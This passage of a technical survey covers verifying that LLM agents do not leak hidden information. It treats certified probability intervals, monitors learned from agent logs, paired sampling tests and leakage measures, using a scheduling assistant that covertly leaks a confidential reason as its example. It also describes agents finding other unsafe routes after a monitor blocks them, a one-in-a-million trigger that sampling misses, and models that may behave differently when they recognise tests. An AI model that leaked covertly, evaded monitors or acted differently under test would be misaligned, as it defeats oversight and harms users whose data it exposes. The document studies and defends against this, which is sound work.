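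One task tested whether the models would continue a text without toxic language, as judged by an automatic classifier. Wadhwa and colleagues called a prompt safe if the probability of a non-toxic answer was certain to be at least 0.9, risky if it was certain to be lower, and open if the interval did not settle the question. Most of the 300 prompts were adversarial by design, so the results do not describe ordinary use:

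| Model | Average interval for a non-toxic answer | Safe | Risky | Open |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 0.684–0.908 | 142 | 54 | 104 |
| Qwen3-30B | 0.566–0.786 | 74 | 93 | 133 |
| Gemma-3-12B | 0.031–0.317 | 1 | 281 | 18 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 0.004–0.394 | 0 | 262 | 38 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 0.022–0.237 | 1 | 279 | 20 |

Even wide intervals can show whether a probability is above 0.9 when the true value is far from 0.9, as it was for most prompts given to the last three models.

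Reasoning models pose a further problem because they can write thousands of tokens before they answer. Wadhwa and colleagues sampled the reasoning and calculated bounds only for the answer that followed. In a coding task, they looked at samples of reasoning that contained a secure draft of the code. For two models, 22% and 49% of these samples led to a final answer with more than a 10% chance of being insecure. The bound is certain for each sample of reasoning, but any conclusion about the model as a whole is statistical.

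### Comparing intervals from two contexts

Covert leakage and inconsistency are differences between contexts, so a certified interval for one context is not enough to check for them. Gross and colleagues came closest to comparing contexts when they replaced "player" with synonyms such as "athlete" and "contestant". The probability of male terms changed considerably, but they did not calculate how much of the change the discarded text could explain. None of these papers compares certified intervals from two contexts, so the derivation below is original, though it uses little more than subtraction.

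Suppose that the probability of an event lies between a and b in one context, where its true value is p, and between a′ and b′ in another, where its true value is p′. The difference is smallest when p is as low as possible and p′ as high as possible, and largest in the opposite case:

a − b′ ≤ p − p′ ≤ b − a′

For the leaking assistant, the probability of slot 10 is between 0.88 and 0.93 with a meeting and between 0.57 and 0.63 with an interview. The two probabilities differ by at least 0.88 − 0.63 = 0.25 and at most 0.93 − 0.57 = 0.36. This proves that the assistant violates a tolerance of 0.05, even though the program discarded 5% of the probability in one context and 6% in the other.

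Compliance is harder to prove. Suppose the intervals for the assistant that ignores the reason are 0.70 to 0.80 and 0.72 to 0.78. The difference then lies between −0.08 and 0.08. The true difference is zero, but the intervals are too wide to show whether it is within a tolerance of 0.05.

The width of the range of possible differences is the sum of the two intervals' widths. To prove that a difference lies between −0.05 and 0.05, the program must therefore reduce the combined discarded probability to 0.10 or less, and 0.10 is enough only if the range is centred on zero. The average intervals in the toxicity task were about 0.2 to 0.4 wide, so two of them could not establish a tolerance of 0.05.

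The same approach works for many outputs at once. Group the finished texts by what they disclose, and let S be the sum, over all disclosures, of the absolute differences between the two chains' probabilities. If the chains discarded r and r′, the total variation distance satisfies

½ × (S − r − r′) ≤ TV ≤ ½ × (S + r + r′)

This follows from the triangle inequality, since the discarded texts can change the sum by at most r + r′. In the leaking assistant's chains, the probabilities differ by 0.31 for slot 10 and by 0.30 for slot 11, so S is 0.61 and the distance lies between 0.25 and 0.36, as before. With 20 possible slots, the program computes 20 differences instead of checking a million groups of slots.

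Ratios are more sensitive to discarded text. The probability that slot 11 is offered is between 0.07 and 0.12 with a meeting and between 0.37 and 0.43 with an interview, so the offer is 3.1 to 6.1 times as likely with an interview. If a revealing message does not appear in the meeting's chain, the lower bound on its probability with a meeting is zero, so the ratio has no upper bound. A partial chain therefore cannot certify a pure ratio bound like differential privacy's when the discarded text could contain such a message.

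A developer can make the comparison easier by restricting the output. If the model only chooses a slot and ordinary software writes the message around it, the Markov chain needs a few branches instead of one for every possible wording. This works only if the model chooses without first writing out long reasoning, because the chain would then need branches for the possible wordings of that reasoning.

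### Chains learned from an agent's logs

An agent's run may contain thousands of tokens and tool replies that the analyst cannot predict, so a chain of prefixes is infeasible to build. A coarser chain records only the facts that matter for a requirement. *ProbGuard* (Wang, Poskitt and colleagues, 2025) learns such chains from logs. In one example, a household robot must not leave the kitchen for too long while the stove is on, so each abstract state records whether the stove is on, whether the robot is in the kitchen and whether the time limit has passed.

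The method estimates transition probabilities by counting moves in the logs. For example, 31 of 184 moves from the state "stove off, robot in the kitchen" led to a state with the stove on, which gives a probability of about 17%. The method adds a small count to every physically possible move so that moves missing from the logs do not get a probability of zero. While the agent runs, a monitor looks up the probability that the agent will stay safe, given its current state, and intervenes if that probability is too low.

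Wang and colleagues tested the monitor on simulated household tasks with an agent that used GPT-4o mini:

| Response when the probability of staying safe falls below 0.9 | Unsafe behaviour | Tasks completed |
|---|---|---|
| None | 40.6% | 59.4% |
| Add a warning to the agent's prompt | 14.1% | 47.7% |
| Stop the agent | 2.6% | 10.4% |

These results show that the predictions were useful, but not that they were accurate. Wang and colleagues prove that, with enough logs, the probability from the learned chain falls within a chosen margin of the true probability at a chosen confidence level. For a margin of 0.1 and 95% confidence, the household tasks would need between 530 and about 100,000 runs. The experiments used 30 runs per task, so the guarantee does not apply to them.

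Even with enough runs, the guarantee covers only sampling error. It assumes that the agent behaves like a Markov chain over the chosen states, and Wang and colleagues acknowledge that it does not cover errors from a poor choice of states.

For example, if the scheduling assistant's states leave out the hidden reason, the leak disappears from the model. However many logs the analyst collects, the learned chain gives slot 10 a probability of 0.75, the same as it would for the assistant that ignores the reason.

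Omitting memory from the chain causes a different error. Suppose the assistant repeats its first offer whenever a colleague asks again. For an ordinary meeting, it offers slot 10 twice with probability 0.9. A chain that does not record the first offer treats the two offers as independent and gives 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81.

If the states are adequate, learned chains can support the same comparison as certified intervals, but the conclusion holds only with a certain level of confidence. Suppose the estimates for slot 10 are 0.9 and 0.6, each within 0.1 of the truth with 95% confidence. The difference is then between 0.1 and 0.5 with at least 90% confidence, because each estimate could be off by more than 0.1 up to 5% of the time.

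A monitor's interventions can also make the learned chain outdated, since the logs describe how the agent behaved without them. *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (Dantas, Nowroozi and colleagues, 2026), a review of 38 studies, describes one in which agents found other unsafe routes after a monitor blocked their actions. The monitor blocked 94% of unsafe actions, but in most settings the agents completed fewer than 5% of tasks both safely and correctly. The review rates the certainty of most such findings as very low, because each depends on only one or two studies.

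### Uncertain facts about one run

Another way to avoid modelling the whole agent is to calculate the risk of its next action from what it has done so far. *Efficient and Sound Probabilistic Verification for AI Agents* (Solko-Breslin, Mudrakarta et al., 2026) does this for policies that depend on uncertain facts, such as whether a file contains sensitive data.

In their example, an agent uses a tool to redact sensitive data from file A, merges the result with file B and prepares to send the merged file to an outsider. File A is sensitive with probability 0.9, file B is sensitive with probability 0.2, and the redaction tool fails with probability 0.1. The merged file is sensitive if file B is sensitive, or if file A is sensitive and the redaction fails.

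If the three facts are independent, the second route has probability 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.09, and the total risk is 0.09 + 0.2 − 0.09 × 0.2 = 0.272. But the facts may be related. In the worst case, the tool fails only when A is sensitive and never when B is. The second route's probability then rises to 0.1, and the total risk is 0.1 + 0.2 = 0.3. A monitor that blocks actions with a risk of 30% or more would stop the agent if it used the worst case, but not if it assumed independence.

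Calculating the exact worst case takes time that grows exponentially with the number of facts. Solko-Breslin and colleagues replace it with a faster calculation that tracks facts only individually and in pairs. The result can overestimate the worst case but never underestimate it.

On 197 sequences of shell commands, the method flagged every action whose worst-case risk exceeded the limit and took 0.22 seconds on average. A simulation that assumed independence missed 30% to 40% of these actions. The researchers generated the probabilities at random and used the exact worst case as the correct answer, so the test measures how well the methods calculate risk, not how many real leaks they prevent.

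The guarantee depends on probabilities such as a tool's failure rate, which developers have to estimate from tests. Solko-Breslin and colleagues assume that an attacker cannot change that rate, for example by writing data in a form that the redaction tool tends to miss. Worst-case limits also become uninformative in long runs. If an agent merges 20 files that each have a 5% chance of being sensitive, the worst-case risk is 100%, compared with 64% if the files are independent.

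The method builds on the earlier idea of labelling sensitive data and adds probabilities to the labels. It could limit the risk that the scheduling assistant sends a colleague text from a confidential calendar entry. But it evaluates the data in only one run, so it cannot show whether the assistant would have offered a different slot if the reason had been different.

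## Testing comparisons between distributions by sampling

Long agent tasks are too large for the model checkers described so far. In their review, Dantas and colleagues found no study that model-checked an agent's plans for realistic tasks with hundreds of actions. In statistical model checking, a tester runs the system many times, checks the recorded runs against the requirement, and reports a verdict with an upper limit on the probability that the verdict is wrong. This method does not need a mathematical model of the agent.

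Running the agent takes most of the time. *Towards Agentic Agent-based Models* (2026) applies the method to two versions of a simulation, one of which uses a language model to control a single agent. Each version needed only 20 runs because the results varied little. Those runs took about 2 seconds without the language model and 8,917 seconds (about two and a half hours) with it.

### A paired test

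To test the scheduling assistant for a covert leak, a tester can hold the conversation fixed and change only the protected part:

1. Fix the colleague's request and the free and busy slots.
2. Write two versions of the calendar that differ only in the hidden reason.
3. Run the assistant many times on each version, in random order, with its memory cleared before each run.
4. Label each message with the slot it offers, using a program that cannot see the reason.
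5. Compare how often the assistant offers slot 10 in the two versions.

The random order matters because an assistant's behaviour can drift during a test, for example as server load changes. If the tester ran every meeting in the morning and every interview in the afternoon, the drift would look like a leak.

In longer conversations, it is harder to keep the colleague's messages the same across versions, because the second message normally depends on the first offer. Scripted messages stay the same but may not make sense after an unexpected offer. A second language model can instead play the colleague, with the same instructions in both versions and no access to the reason. Any difference between the two distributions of conversations then comes from the assistant.

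### How many runs the test needs

Suppose the assistant offers slot 10 with probability p for a meeting and p′ for an interview. For a 5% chance of a false alarm and an 80% chance of detecting a real difference, a standard approximation gives the number of runs per context:

n ≈ (1.96 + 0.84)² × (p(1 − p) + p′(1 − p′)) / (p − p′)²

The 1.96 comes from the false-alarm rate and the 0.84 from the chance of detection. For probabilities of 0.9 and 0.6, the formula gives 29 runs per context. The tester would typically see about 26 offers of slot 10 for a meeting and 17 for an interview.

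Detecting a difference between the rates of rare events takes far more runs. A tester needs about 23,500 runs per context to distinguish a harm rate of 0.001 from one of 0.002.

A developer may want to estimate the two rates as well as test whether they differ. Hoeffding's inequality gives a sufficient number of runs whatever the true rate is:

n ≥ ln(2/δ) / (2ε²)

Here ε is the margin of error and δ is the permitted chance that the estimate falls outside it. For 95% confidence that both estimates are within 0.01 of the true values, δ is 0.025 for each estimate, half of the permitted 5%, and n is about 21,900 runs per context. The estimated difference is then within 0.02 of the true difference.

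The calculation is simpler if a tester sees no violations. An agent that violates a rule with probability p has a (1 − p)ⁿ chance of completing n runs without a violation. That chance falls to 5% when p is about 3/n, so n clean runs give an upper limit on p of about 3/n with 95% confidence. The 3.7% limit in the audit of Claude Sonnet 4.6 comes from this calculation, with 80 clean episodes. A limit of one in 1,000 requires about 3,000 clean runs.

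### Why the requirement needs a tolerance

No sample can confirm that two probabilities are exactly equal. Suppose the assistant offers slot 10 with probability 0.75 for a meeting and 0.7501 for an interview. By the formula above, a tester would need about 294 million runs per context to detect the difference reliably, and could still miss a smaller one.

With enough runs, a test of exact equality would also fail nearly every agent, because language models rarely meet exact noninterference. Canonne, Jain and colleagues (2021), in *The Price of Tolerance in Distribution Testing*, note that statisticians have long criticised tests of exact equality for similar reasons. They instead study tests with two limits. Such a test should pass a system if the distance between its distributions is at most the lower limit and fail it if the distance is at least the upper limit. Either result is acceptable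 between the limits.

A test can fail to find a difference without showing that the difference is small. With 29 runs per context, the 95% confidence interval for the assistant that ignores the reason extends about 0.22 on either side of the observed difference. A tester needs about 1,285 runs per context to show that the difference is below 0.05, with a 5% risk of wrongly passing an assistant whose difference is exactly 0.05 and an 80% chance of passing the one that ignores the reason. That is about 44 times as many runs as it takes to detect the leaking assistant.

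### Many possible outputs

When there are only two slots, one probability describes the whole distribution. For n possible outputs, Chan, Diakonikolas and colleagues (2013), in *Optimal Algorithms for Testing Closeness of Discrete Distributions*, determined how many runs it takes to tell two equal distributions from two that are at least ε apart. The number grows in proportion to the larger of

n^(2/3) / ε^(4/3) and n^(1/2) / ε²

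and no test can improve on this by more than a constant factor.

The earlier example of two sets of a million messages shows why the number of outputs matters. If a tester draws 100 messages for a meeting and 100 for an interview, all 200 will probably be different, whether the assistant uses the same million messages for both or two separate sets. If the tester draws 2,000 for each, there would be about four matches between the samples if the set is shared and none if the sets are separate.

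Testing is harder when the two distributions give common outputs the same probabilities and differ only on rare ones, as in the hard examples in *Testing Closeness of Discrete Distributions* (2010). Most of the repeated outputs that a tester sees are then common ones, which provide no evidence of the difference.

Allowing a tolerance requires more runs. Canonne and colleagues report that if the lower limit is half the upper one, the number of runs grows in proportion to n/log n, so the tester needs almost as many runs as there are possible outputs.

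If the hidden reason has more than two possible values, the tester can test the independence condition in the purpose requirement directly. Diakonikolas, Gouleakis and colleagues (2020), in *Optimal Testing of Discrete Distributions with High Probability*, show that for n disclosures and m reasons, with n at least m, the number of runs grows in proportion to

n^(2/3) × m^(1/3) / ε^(4/3) + (nm)^(1/2) / ε²

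for a fixed error rate. Comparing m separate distributions takes the same order of runs in total, but that test only detects a large average distance. If one reason in 100 leaks completely and the others not at all, the average distance is only 0.01.

Diakonikolas and colleagues compare two contexts by taking two samples from each. They add up the differences in output counts between contexts and subtract the differences between samples from the same context. If the assistant ignores the reason, the result averages zero. With 100 runs per sample, it averages about 100 for the leaking assistant.

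At these growth rates, a tester cannot compare free text message by message. For the 9.5 × 10⁹³ possible texts of 20 tokens, n^(2/3) is more than 10⁶². This is a worst case, since most of these texts have almost no probability, but a tester cannot assume that a leak will appear in the common ones.

The tester should therefore reduce each message to a few categories before comparing, such as the slot offered and whether the message gives a reason. Grouping outputs cannot increase the total variation distance, so if the distributions over categories differ, the distributions over full texts differ too. A pass covers only the chosen categories.

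Labelling mistakes also make differences harder to detect. If the labelling program randomly swaps the two slots in 10% of messages, the apparent probabilities become 0.82 and 0.58 instead of 0.9 and 0.6. The tester then needs 54 runs per context instead of 29.

### Algorithms for comparing runs

In *Statistical Verification of Hyperproperties for Cyber-Physical Systems*, Wang, Zarei and colleagues (2019) test requirements on pairs or larger groups of runs. In one experiment, they simulated a Toyota engine with random variation in its speed and measured how long the air-fuel mixture took to return close to its target. They asked how closely these times agreed between two runs.

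The algorithm draws pairs of runs in batches and counts the pairs that meet the requirement. It then calculates the confidence of its verdict by the Clopper–Pearson method, which gives exact confidence intervals for a proportion, and stops when the confidence is high enough. Its verdicts were that the times differed by less than 0.20 seconds in at least 99% of pairs, but by less than 0.15 seconds in fewer than 99%. The average number of samples needed for a verdict ranged from 66 to 460.

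To compare two probabilities, the algorithm looks for a range around each estimate such that the comparison gives the same result for any pair of values from the two ranges. For example, a tester can show that the scheduling assistant's leak exceeds 0.05 by establishing that the probability of slot 10 is above 0.78 for a meeting and below 0.73 for an interview.

The algorithm also handles nested probabilities, such as "in at least 95% of calendars, changing the reason changes the probability of slot 10 by at most 0.05". Applied to the assistant, it would work as follows:

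1. Sample calendars at random, say 500 of them.
2. Run the paired test on each calendar, with at most a 1% chance of a wrong verdict.
3. Allow for wrong verdicts. If each has a 1% chance of being wrong, there is only about a 1.4% chance that more than 10 of the 500 are.
4. Take the worst case. If all 500 calendars pass, assume that 10 of them should have failed.
5. Test whether 10 failures in 500 are few enough to support the 95% claim. They are, and the total chance of error stays at about 1.4%.

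For an assistant that always offers slot 10 with probability 0.75, the paired test needs about 3,600 runs per reason to keep both kinds of error at 1%, and the whole procedure would take about 3.6 million runs.

The proof that the algorithm keeps to its stated error rate has a gap. The algorithm checks its confidence after every batch and stops once it is confident enough, but the proof uses an error bound that holds only for a sample size fixed in advance. Repeated checks make a wrong verdict more likely. For example, testing two identical contexts for a difference at the 5% level after each of ten equal batches produces a false alarm about 19% of the time. In the experiments, at least 98% of verdicts were correct in every set-up, so the problem may be small unless the true probability is close to the threshold.

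The sequential probability ratio test, which is designed for repeated checks, compares how likely the data so far are under two hypotheses. Suppose a tester wants to know whether an agent's harm rate is at most 0.001 or at least 0.002. Each harmful run doubles the likelihood ratio in favor of the higher rate, and each harmless run reduces it by about 0.1%. For a 1% error rate, the test stops when the data are 99 times as likely under one hypothesis as under the other. About 4,600 harmless runs in a row would be enough to accept the lower rate. *Statistical Model Checking for Hyperproperties* (Wang, Nalluri et al., 2019) extends this basic test to comparisons between several probabilities.

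The test requires a gap between the two hypotheses, here from 0.001 to 0.002. Without the gap, the hypotheses would be identical, so no data could separate them. If the true rate lies inside the gap, the error guarantee does not apply.

Wang, Nalluri and colleagues tested probabilistic noninterference on a program with up to 100 threads that run in random order. A secret bit determines how long each thread runs, which affects which thread finishes last and therefore the program's public output. With 100 threads, the program has at least 100! states (about 10¹⁵⁸), too many for an exhaustive model checker to list. The test found the leak with about 650 samples when the gap extended 0.01 on either side of the threshold, and about 6,600 when it extended 0.001. The 6,600-sample test took about seven seconds, and all 100 repetitions gave the correct verdict.

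### Averages and worst cases

A more recent logic replaces "for all runs" and "there is a run" with the minimum, maximum and average over runs. Ahmadian and Torfah (2026), in *Statistical Verification of Quantitative Hyperproperties*, use it to measure the size of a violation. For the scheduling assistant, a formula could express the largest difference in the probability of slot 10 between any two calendars with the same authorised view.

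Their tool, SVHyper, estimates averages with Hoeffding's inequality. When a formula combines several estimates, the tool divides the permitted error and chance of failure among them. On the threaded program with 50 threads, a tolerance of 0.05 required 8,122 samples and gave an estimated leak of 0.169, while a tolerance of 0.01 required 203,008 samples and gave 0.153. Making the estimate five times as precise took 25 times as many samples. Wang, Nalluri and colleagues needed fewer samples because their test gives only a yes or no answer.

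A maximum is harder to estimate because the sample may not contain it. SVHyper takes the highest sampled values (such as the top 5%), fits a curve to how quickly they thin out, and extrapolates to the point where the curve ends. In one test, it estimated how likely an attacker's best single guess was to match a user's password. With 10¹² possible passwords and 37 million samples, its estimate was 0.052, and the true value was 0.050. The method assumes that the values thin out smoothly towards the maximum.

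Extrapolation does not work for yes-or-no requirements, so SVHyper looks for a single violation. If it finds none, it stops once it can conclude, by the same reasoning as the 3/n rule, that violations are rarer than the tolerance. In a test on a circuit that controls a communication bus, an exhaustive model checker found a violation in which an address influenced the data sent. SVHyper drew 90,000 samples with a tolerance of 0.05 and reported that the requirement held. Ahmadian and Torfah explain that the violation was rarer than the tolerance.

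### Most contexts or every context

Suppose the scheduling assistant ignores the hidden reason unless the calendar contains a certain project name, which one calendar in a million does. For those calendars, the assistant offers slot 10 for every meeting and slot 11 for every interview. The total variation distance is 1 for those calendars and 0 for all others, so the average distance is one in a million but the maximum is 1.

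A tester who samples 10,000 calendars has a 99% chance of never seeing the name. More runs on the same calendars would not help, because without the name this assistant behaves exactly like one with no trigger. Extrapolating from the sampled distances to a maximum would not help either, because they would all be zero.

If the tester samples three million calendars and none leaks, the 3/n rule gives an upper bound of about one in a million on the share of calendars that leak, with 95% confidence. More sampling can lower this bound, but not to zero while some calendars remain untested. Sampling can therefore support a claim about the average over calendars like those sampled, or about most of them, but not about every calendar.

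A one-in-a-million trigger can still matter, because an assistant that handles ten million requests a day would encounter the project name about ten times a day. An attacker who knows the name could ensure that it appears by putting it in a meeting invitation. The limit also applies only to contexts drawn in the same way as the sample, so it may not hold in real use if the model recognises tests and behaves differently outside them.

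The tester has to measure the size of the difference in each calendar before averaging, because differences in opposite directions can cancel. Suppose the assistant favours slot 10 for meetings in half of all calendars and for interviews in the other half, by the same amount. If the tester combined the runs from all calendars first, they would show no difference and the tester would miss the leak.

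A developer can support a claim about every context by testing all of them if there are few enough. Otherwise, the developer needs an argument from the system's design, such as a proof that the model never receives the reason.

### Dependent runs, multiple comparisons and model updates

The calculations above assume that runs are independent. Suppose a tester runs the assistant 50 times on each of 20 calendars and finds no violations. Treating these as 1,000 independent runs gives an upper limit of 0.3% on the violation rate. But if the assistant always leaks on some calendars and never on others, all 50 runs on a calendar give the same result. The tester then has only 20 observations, and the upper limit on the share of leaking calendars is about 14%. Saved replies and memory carried over from earlier runs can also make runs dependent.

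Comparing many contexts makes false alarms more likely. If a tester compares 20 pairs of contexts at the 5% level and none differs, the chance of at least one false alarm is 64%, assuming the tests are independent. The Bonferroni correction divides the permitted error by the number of comparisons. To distinguish a probability of 0.9 from one of 0.6, the tester then needs about 55 runs per context for 20 comparisons and 88 for 1,000, up from 29 for a single comparison. Diakonikolas and colleagues prove that even with many possible outputs, the number of runs needed grows slowly as the permitted error shrinks.

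A tester who wants to show that all 20 pairs are within tolerance needs every pair to pass. One real violation therefore has at most a 5% chance of going undetected, even without a correction. But if each compliant pair has only an 80% chance of passing, all 20 will pass just 1% of the time, so the tester needs more runs to avoid rejecting a good system.

A test result also applies only to the version of the model tested, and a provider may change the model without notice. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (2025) describes how to detect such changes. A tester repeatedly sends the same prompt to both versions, requests one token, and compares the average log-probabilities of each possible token. The tester then shuffles the records between the two versions many times to see how often chance alone would produce as large a difference.

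When a provider does not report probabilities, testers can compare the text itself. *You've Changed* (2025) reduces text to numerical linguistic features and compares their distributions in two samples. *Model Equality Testing* (2024) compares samples of whole completions, using a measure of similarity between texts.

If one of these methods detects a change, the developer has to repeat the paired test, because the changed model might not leak more than the old one. If it detects no change, an update could still have added a trigger that none of the prompts contain.

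## Measuring leakage in bits and in an adversary's gain

A paired test can show that the scheduling assistant's offers depend on the hidden reason. The user would also want to know how much a colleague can learn from an offer, and what the colleague could do with that information. Quantitative information flow is the field that measures this, and it exists because many useful systems have to leak a little information. *Measuring Information Leakage using Gain Functions* (Chatzikokolakis, Alvim and colleagues, 2013) notes that even a login program reveals something about the right password when it rejects a wrong one.

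### The channel matrix

A channel matrix describes a system with one row for each secret and one column for each observation. The entry C(x, y) is the probability of observation y when the secret is x, so each row adds up to 1. For the leaking assistant:

| Hidden reason | Slot 10 | Slot 11 |
|---|---|---|
| Meeting | 0.9 | 0.1 |
| Interview | 0.6 | 0.4 |

To work out what a colleague learns, we also need the prior π(x), the probability of each secret before the colleague sees an offer. Here each reason has a prior of ½. If the two rows were identical, nothing would leak, whatever the prior.

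### Mutual information

Mutual information answers the question "how much does an observation reduce uncertainty about the secret, on average?" Entropy measures the uncertainty in bits:

H(X) = the sum over secrets x of π(x) × log₂(1/π(x))

I(X;Y) = H(X) − H(X|Y)

where H(X|Y) is the average entropy that remains after the observation. This is the quantity that limited the gap between tests and real use earlier.

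Before an offer, the colleague's uncertainty is 1 bit. After an offer of slot 10, a meeting is 60% likely and the uncertainty is 0.971 bits. After an offer of slot 11, an interview is 80% likely and the uncertainty is 0.722 bits. The assistant offers slot 10 three-quarters of the time, so the average uncertainty after an offer is 0.909 bits. The mutual information is the reduction from 1 bit, which is 0.091 bits.

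Because mutual information is an average, it can understate a serious risk. Suppose two programs each hold a random 64-bit key. The first reveals the whole key in one run out of eight and nothing in the others, while the second always reveals the first eight bits. Both leak 8 bits of mutual information, but an attacker who watches a single run can guess the first program's key with probability about 1/8 and the second's with probability 2⁻⁵⁶.

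### The chance of a correct guess

Cherubin, Chatzikokolakis and Palamidessi (2019), in *F-BLEAU*, credit Geoffrey Smith with showing that mutual information does not represent a realistic attacker. In 2009, Smith proposed a measure based on a different question: how likely is an adversary to guess the secret in one try? This probability is the Bayes vulnerability, before and after the observation:

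V(π) = max over x of π(x)

V(π, C) = the sum over y of [max over x of π(x) × C(x, y)]

The colleague starts with a 0.5 chance of guessing the reason. After seeing the offer, the best strategy is to guess "meeting" for slot 10 and "interview" for slot 11, which is right with probability 0.45 + 0.20 = 0.65. Min-entropy leakage is the logarithm of the ratio:

log₂(V(π, C) / V(π)) = log₂(0.65 / 0.5) = 0.38 bits

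For the two programs with 64-bit keys, min-entropy leakage is 61 bits and 8 bits, so this measure separates them.

Min-entropy leakage can also miss a leak, because it is above zero only when an observation changes the best guess. Suppose only 10% of the hidden reasons are interviews. An offer of slot 11 raises the probability of an interview from 10% to 31%, but "meeting" is still the best guess after either offer. The chance of a correct guess stays at 90%, so the min-entropy leakage is zero.

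### Gain functions

A colleague may not need to be right more often than not. A gain function g(w, x) specifies what an adversary gains by taking action w when the secret is x. The g-vulnerability is the adversary's expected gain from the best action:

V_g(π) = max over w of [the sum over x of π(x) × g(w, x)]

V_g(π, C) = the sum over y of {max over w of [the sum over x of π(x) × C(x, y) × g(w, x)]}

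The g-leakage is the logarithm of the ratio of these two values. If the adversary gains 1 for an exact guess and 0 otherwise, g-leakage equals min-entropy leakage. Other gain functions can reward a guess that is nearly right, allow several tries or penalise mistakes.

Suppose the colleague could tell the user's manager that the user is looking for another job. Telling the manager gains the colleague 100 points if this is true and loses 150 if it is false, while keeping quiet gains nothing. With both reasons equally likely, telling the manager would lose 25 points on average, so the colleague keeps quiet. If the assistant offers slot 11, an interview is 80% likely, and telling the manager gains 50 points on average. The assistant makes that offer a quarter of the time, so the leak raises the colleague's expected gain from 0 to 12.5 points.

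The ratio is undefined here because the starting value is zero. Alvim, Chatzikokolakis and colleagues, in *Additive and multiplicative notions of leakage, and their capacities*, propose measuring the difference as well. In one of their examples, a system holds a random 10-bit password for each of 1,000 users and reveals the password of one user, chosen at random. An adversary's chance of guessing all the passwords rises from 2⁻¹⁰⁰⁰⁰ to 2⁻⁹⁹⁹⁰, and the chance of guessing just one password, no matter whose, rises from 2⁻¹⁰ to 1. Both chances grow by a factor of 1,024, so the g-leakage is 10 bits in both cases, but only the second increase matters in practice. Differences can also mislead. Alvim and colleagues consider an increase from 0.000001 to 0.300001 far more significant than one from 0.4 to 0.7, although the difference is the same.

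### Capacity

An analyst rarely knows an adversary's prior beliefs or aims. Capacity answers the question "how large could the leakage be, whatever they are?" Shannon capacity is the highest mutual information under any prior, which is 0.092 bits for the leaking assistant. Multiplicative capacity is the largest factor by which an observation can raise the g-vulnerability, for any prior and any gain function without negative values:

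multiplicative capacity = the sum over y of [max over x of C(x, y)]

For the leaking assistant, the largest entries in the two columns are 0.9 and 0.4, so the capacity is their sum, 1.3. Seeing an offer can therefore multiply such an adversary's expected gain by at most 1.3.

Alvim and colleagues call this result the Miracle Theorem. The proof replaces each C(x, y) in the formula for V_g(π, C) with the largest entry in its column, which cannot lower the total because no gain is negative. That entry is the same for every secret, so it can be moved outside the inner sum, leaving V_g(π). Adding up the columns gives V_g(π, C) ≤ capacity × V_g(π).

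With two secrets, the multiplicative capacity is 1 plus the total variation distance. The partial Markov chains discussed earlier bound that distance between 0.25 and 0.36, so the capacity is between 1.25 and 1.36.

The bound weakens quickly when a colleague can ask again. If the hidden reason stays the same and the assistant chooses each offer independently, the capacity of several offers together is at most the product of their individual capacities, which is 1.69 for two offers and about 2.2 for three. A colleague who starts with a 50% chance of being right can at most double it, so from the third offer onwards the bound no longer limits the colleague's gain.

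Mutual information gives a limit that stays useful over more offers, because each offer adds to the limit instead of multiplying it. Together, n offers carry at most 0.091 × n bits. Fano's inequality converts this into a limit on how well the colleague can guess the secret. If the secret has two possible values and the colleague guesses wrongly with probability e, the entropy of a coin that lands heads with probability e must be at least the colleague's remaining uncertainty about the secret.

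| Offers seen | Limit from multiplying capacities | Limit from mutual information | Actual chance of a correct guess |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.65 | 0.68 | 0.65 |
| 2 | 0.85 | 0.75 | 0.73 |
| 3 | 1 | 0.80 | 0.76 |
| 10 | 1 | 0.99 | 0.88 |

The second limit also stops being useful at 11 offers. Multiplying capacities gives an exact result when each offer concerns a different, independent secret and the colleague wants to guess all of them.

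### Leakage limits as hyperproperties

A limit on leakage is a hyperproperty, because it depends on how a system's outputs vary with the secret. The number of runs needed to show that a system exceeds the limit depends on how leakage is measured. Yasuoka and Terauchi (2011) analyzed this dependence for deterministic programs in *On Bounding Problems of Quantitative Information Flow*.

If such a program takes no public input and every secret is equally likely, its min-entropy leakage is log₂ of the number of different outputs it can produce. A limit of q bits therefore allows at most 2^q outputs. To show that a program breaks the limit, a tester needs ⌊2^q⌋ + 1 runs with different outputs, where ⌊ ⌋ means rounding down. For a fixed q, the limit is k-safety with k = ⌊2^q⌋ + 1. A limit of 0 bits is ordinary noninterference, which two runs can refute. Refuting a limit of 1 bit takes three runs,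 and refuting a limit of 10 bits takes 1,025.

Self-composition can check the limit by running k copies of the program on different secrets and testing whether at least two outputs always agree. Yasuoka and Terauchi doubt that this is practical, because k grows quickly with q.

When users can supply public inputs, a limit on capacity is still a k-safety property, but a limit on min-entropy leakage under a uniform prior no longer is. A program can contain any given set of leaking runs and still have low average leakage if it leaks nothing on enough other public inputs.

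For mutual information, no fixed number of runs is enough to show that a program exceeds a leakage limit, even without public inputs. Consider a login program that compares the secret password with one fixed guess. With four equally likely passwords, it leaks 0.81 bits. With 1,024, it leaks only 0.011 bits, because the guess is almost always wrong. A tester who has seen one password accepted and one rejected can't tell which version is running. Yasuoka and Terauchi (2012) prove in *Quantitative Information Flow as Safety and Liveness Hyperproperties* that an upper limit on mutual information is a liveness hyperproperty if the number of possible secrets is unlimited, because any finite set of runs can be extended with more runs until the system meets the limit. The login program's min-entropy leakage is 1 bit in both versions, since its reply doubles the chance of guessing the password.

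These theorems do not cover agents that sample their outputs. But if each trace carries its probability, as in Clarkson and Schneider's construction, a similar argument works for multiplicative capacity. The traces "(meeting, 0.9) → slot 10" and "(interview, 0.4) → slot 11" are enough to prove that the capacity is at least 1.3, because further traces cannot lower the largest entry in a column.

### Fixed menus

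A developer can limit an agent's capacity without knowing anything about the model. If the surrounding software passes on only one of N fixed options, the channel matrix has N columns. No entry exceeds 1, so the multiplicative capacity is at most N and the leakage is at most log₂ N bits, even if the model is trying to leak.

*L3M* (Eisenach, George and colleagues, 2026) describes software for running agents that can apply such limits in two directions. In one direction, it limits how much an untrusted web page can influence an agent that sorts bug reports. A small program gives the page to a separate model that has no permissions and asks whether the page reports a particular kind of fault. The program converts the reply to "yes", "no" or "unclear", treating errors and timeouts as "unclear". The agent receives only that word, so each call gives the page at most log₂ 3 (about 1.58) bits of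 influence over it. Instructions hidden in the page can still produce a wrong answer.

The second limits how much information can leave. One agent can read a company's private source code but has no network access. It sends questions to another agent that can search the web but cannot read the code. If each exchange is one message of exactly k bytes, whatever the searching agent sends out contains at most 8k bits of information about the code, however many searches it makes. The length has to be fixed because a variable length could also carry information.

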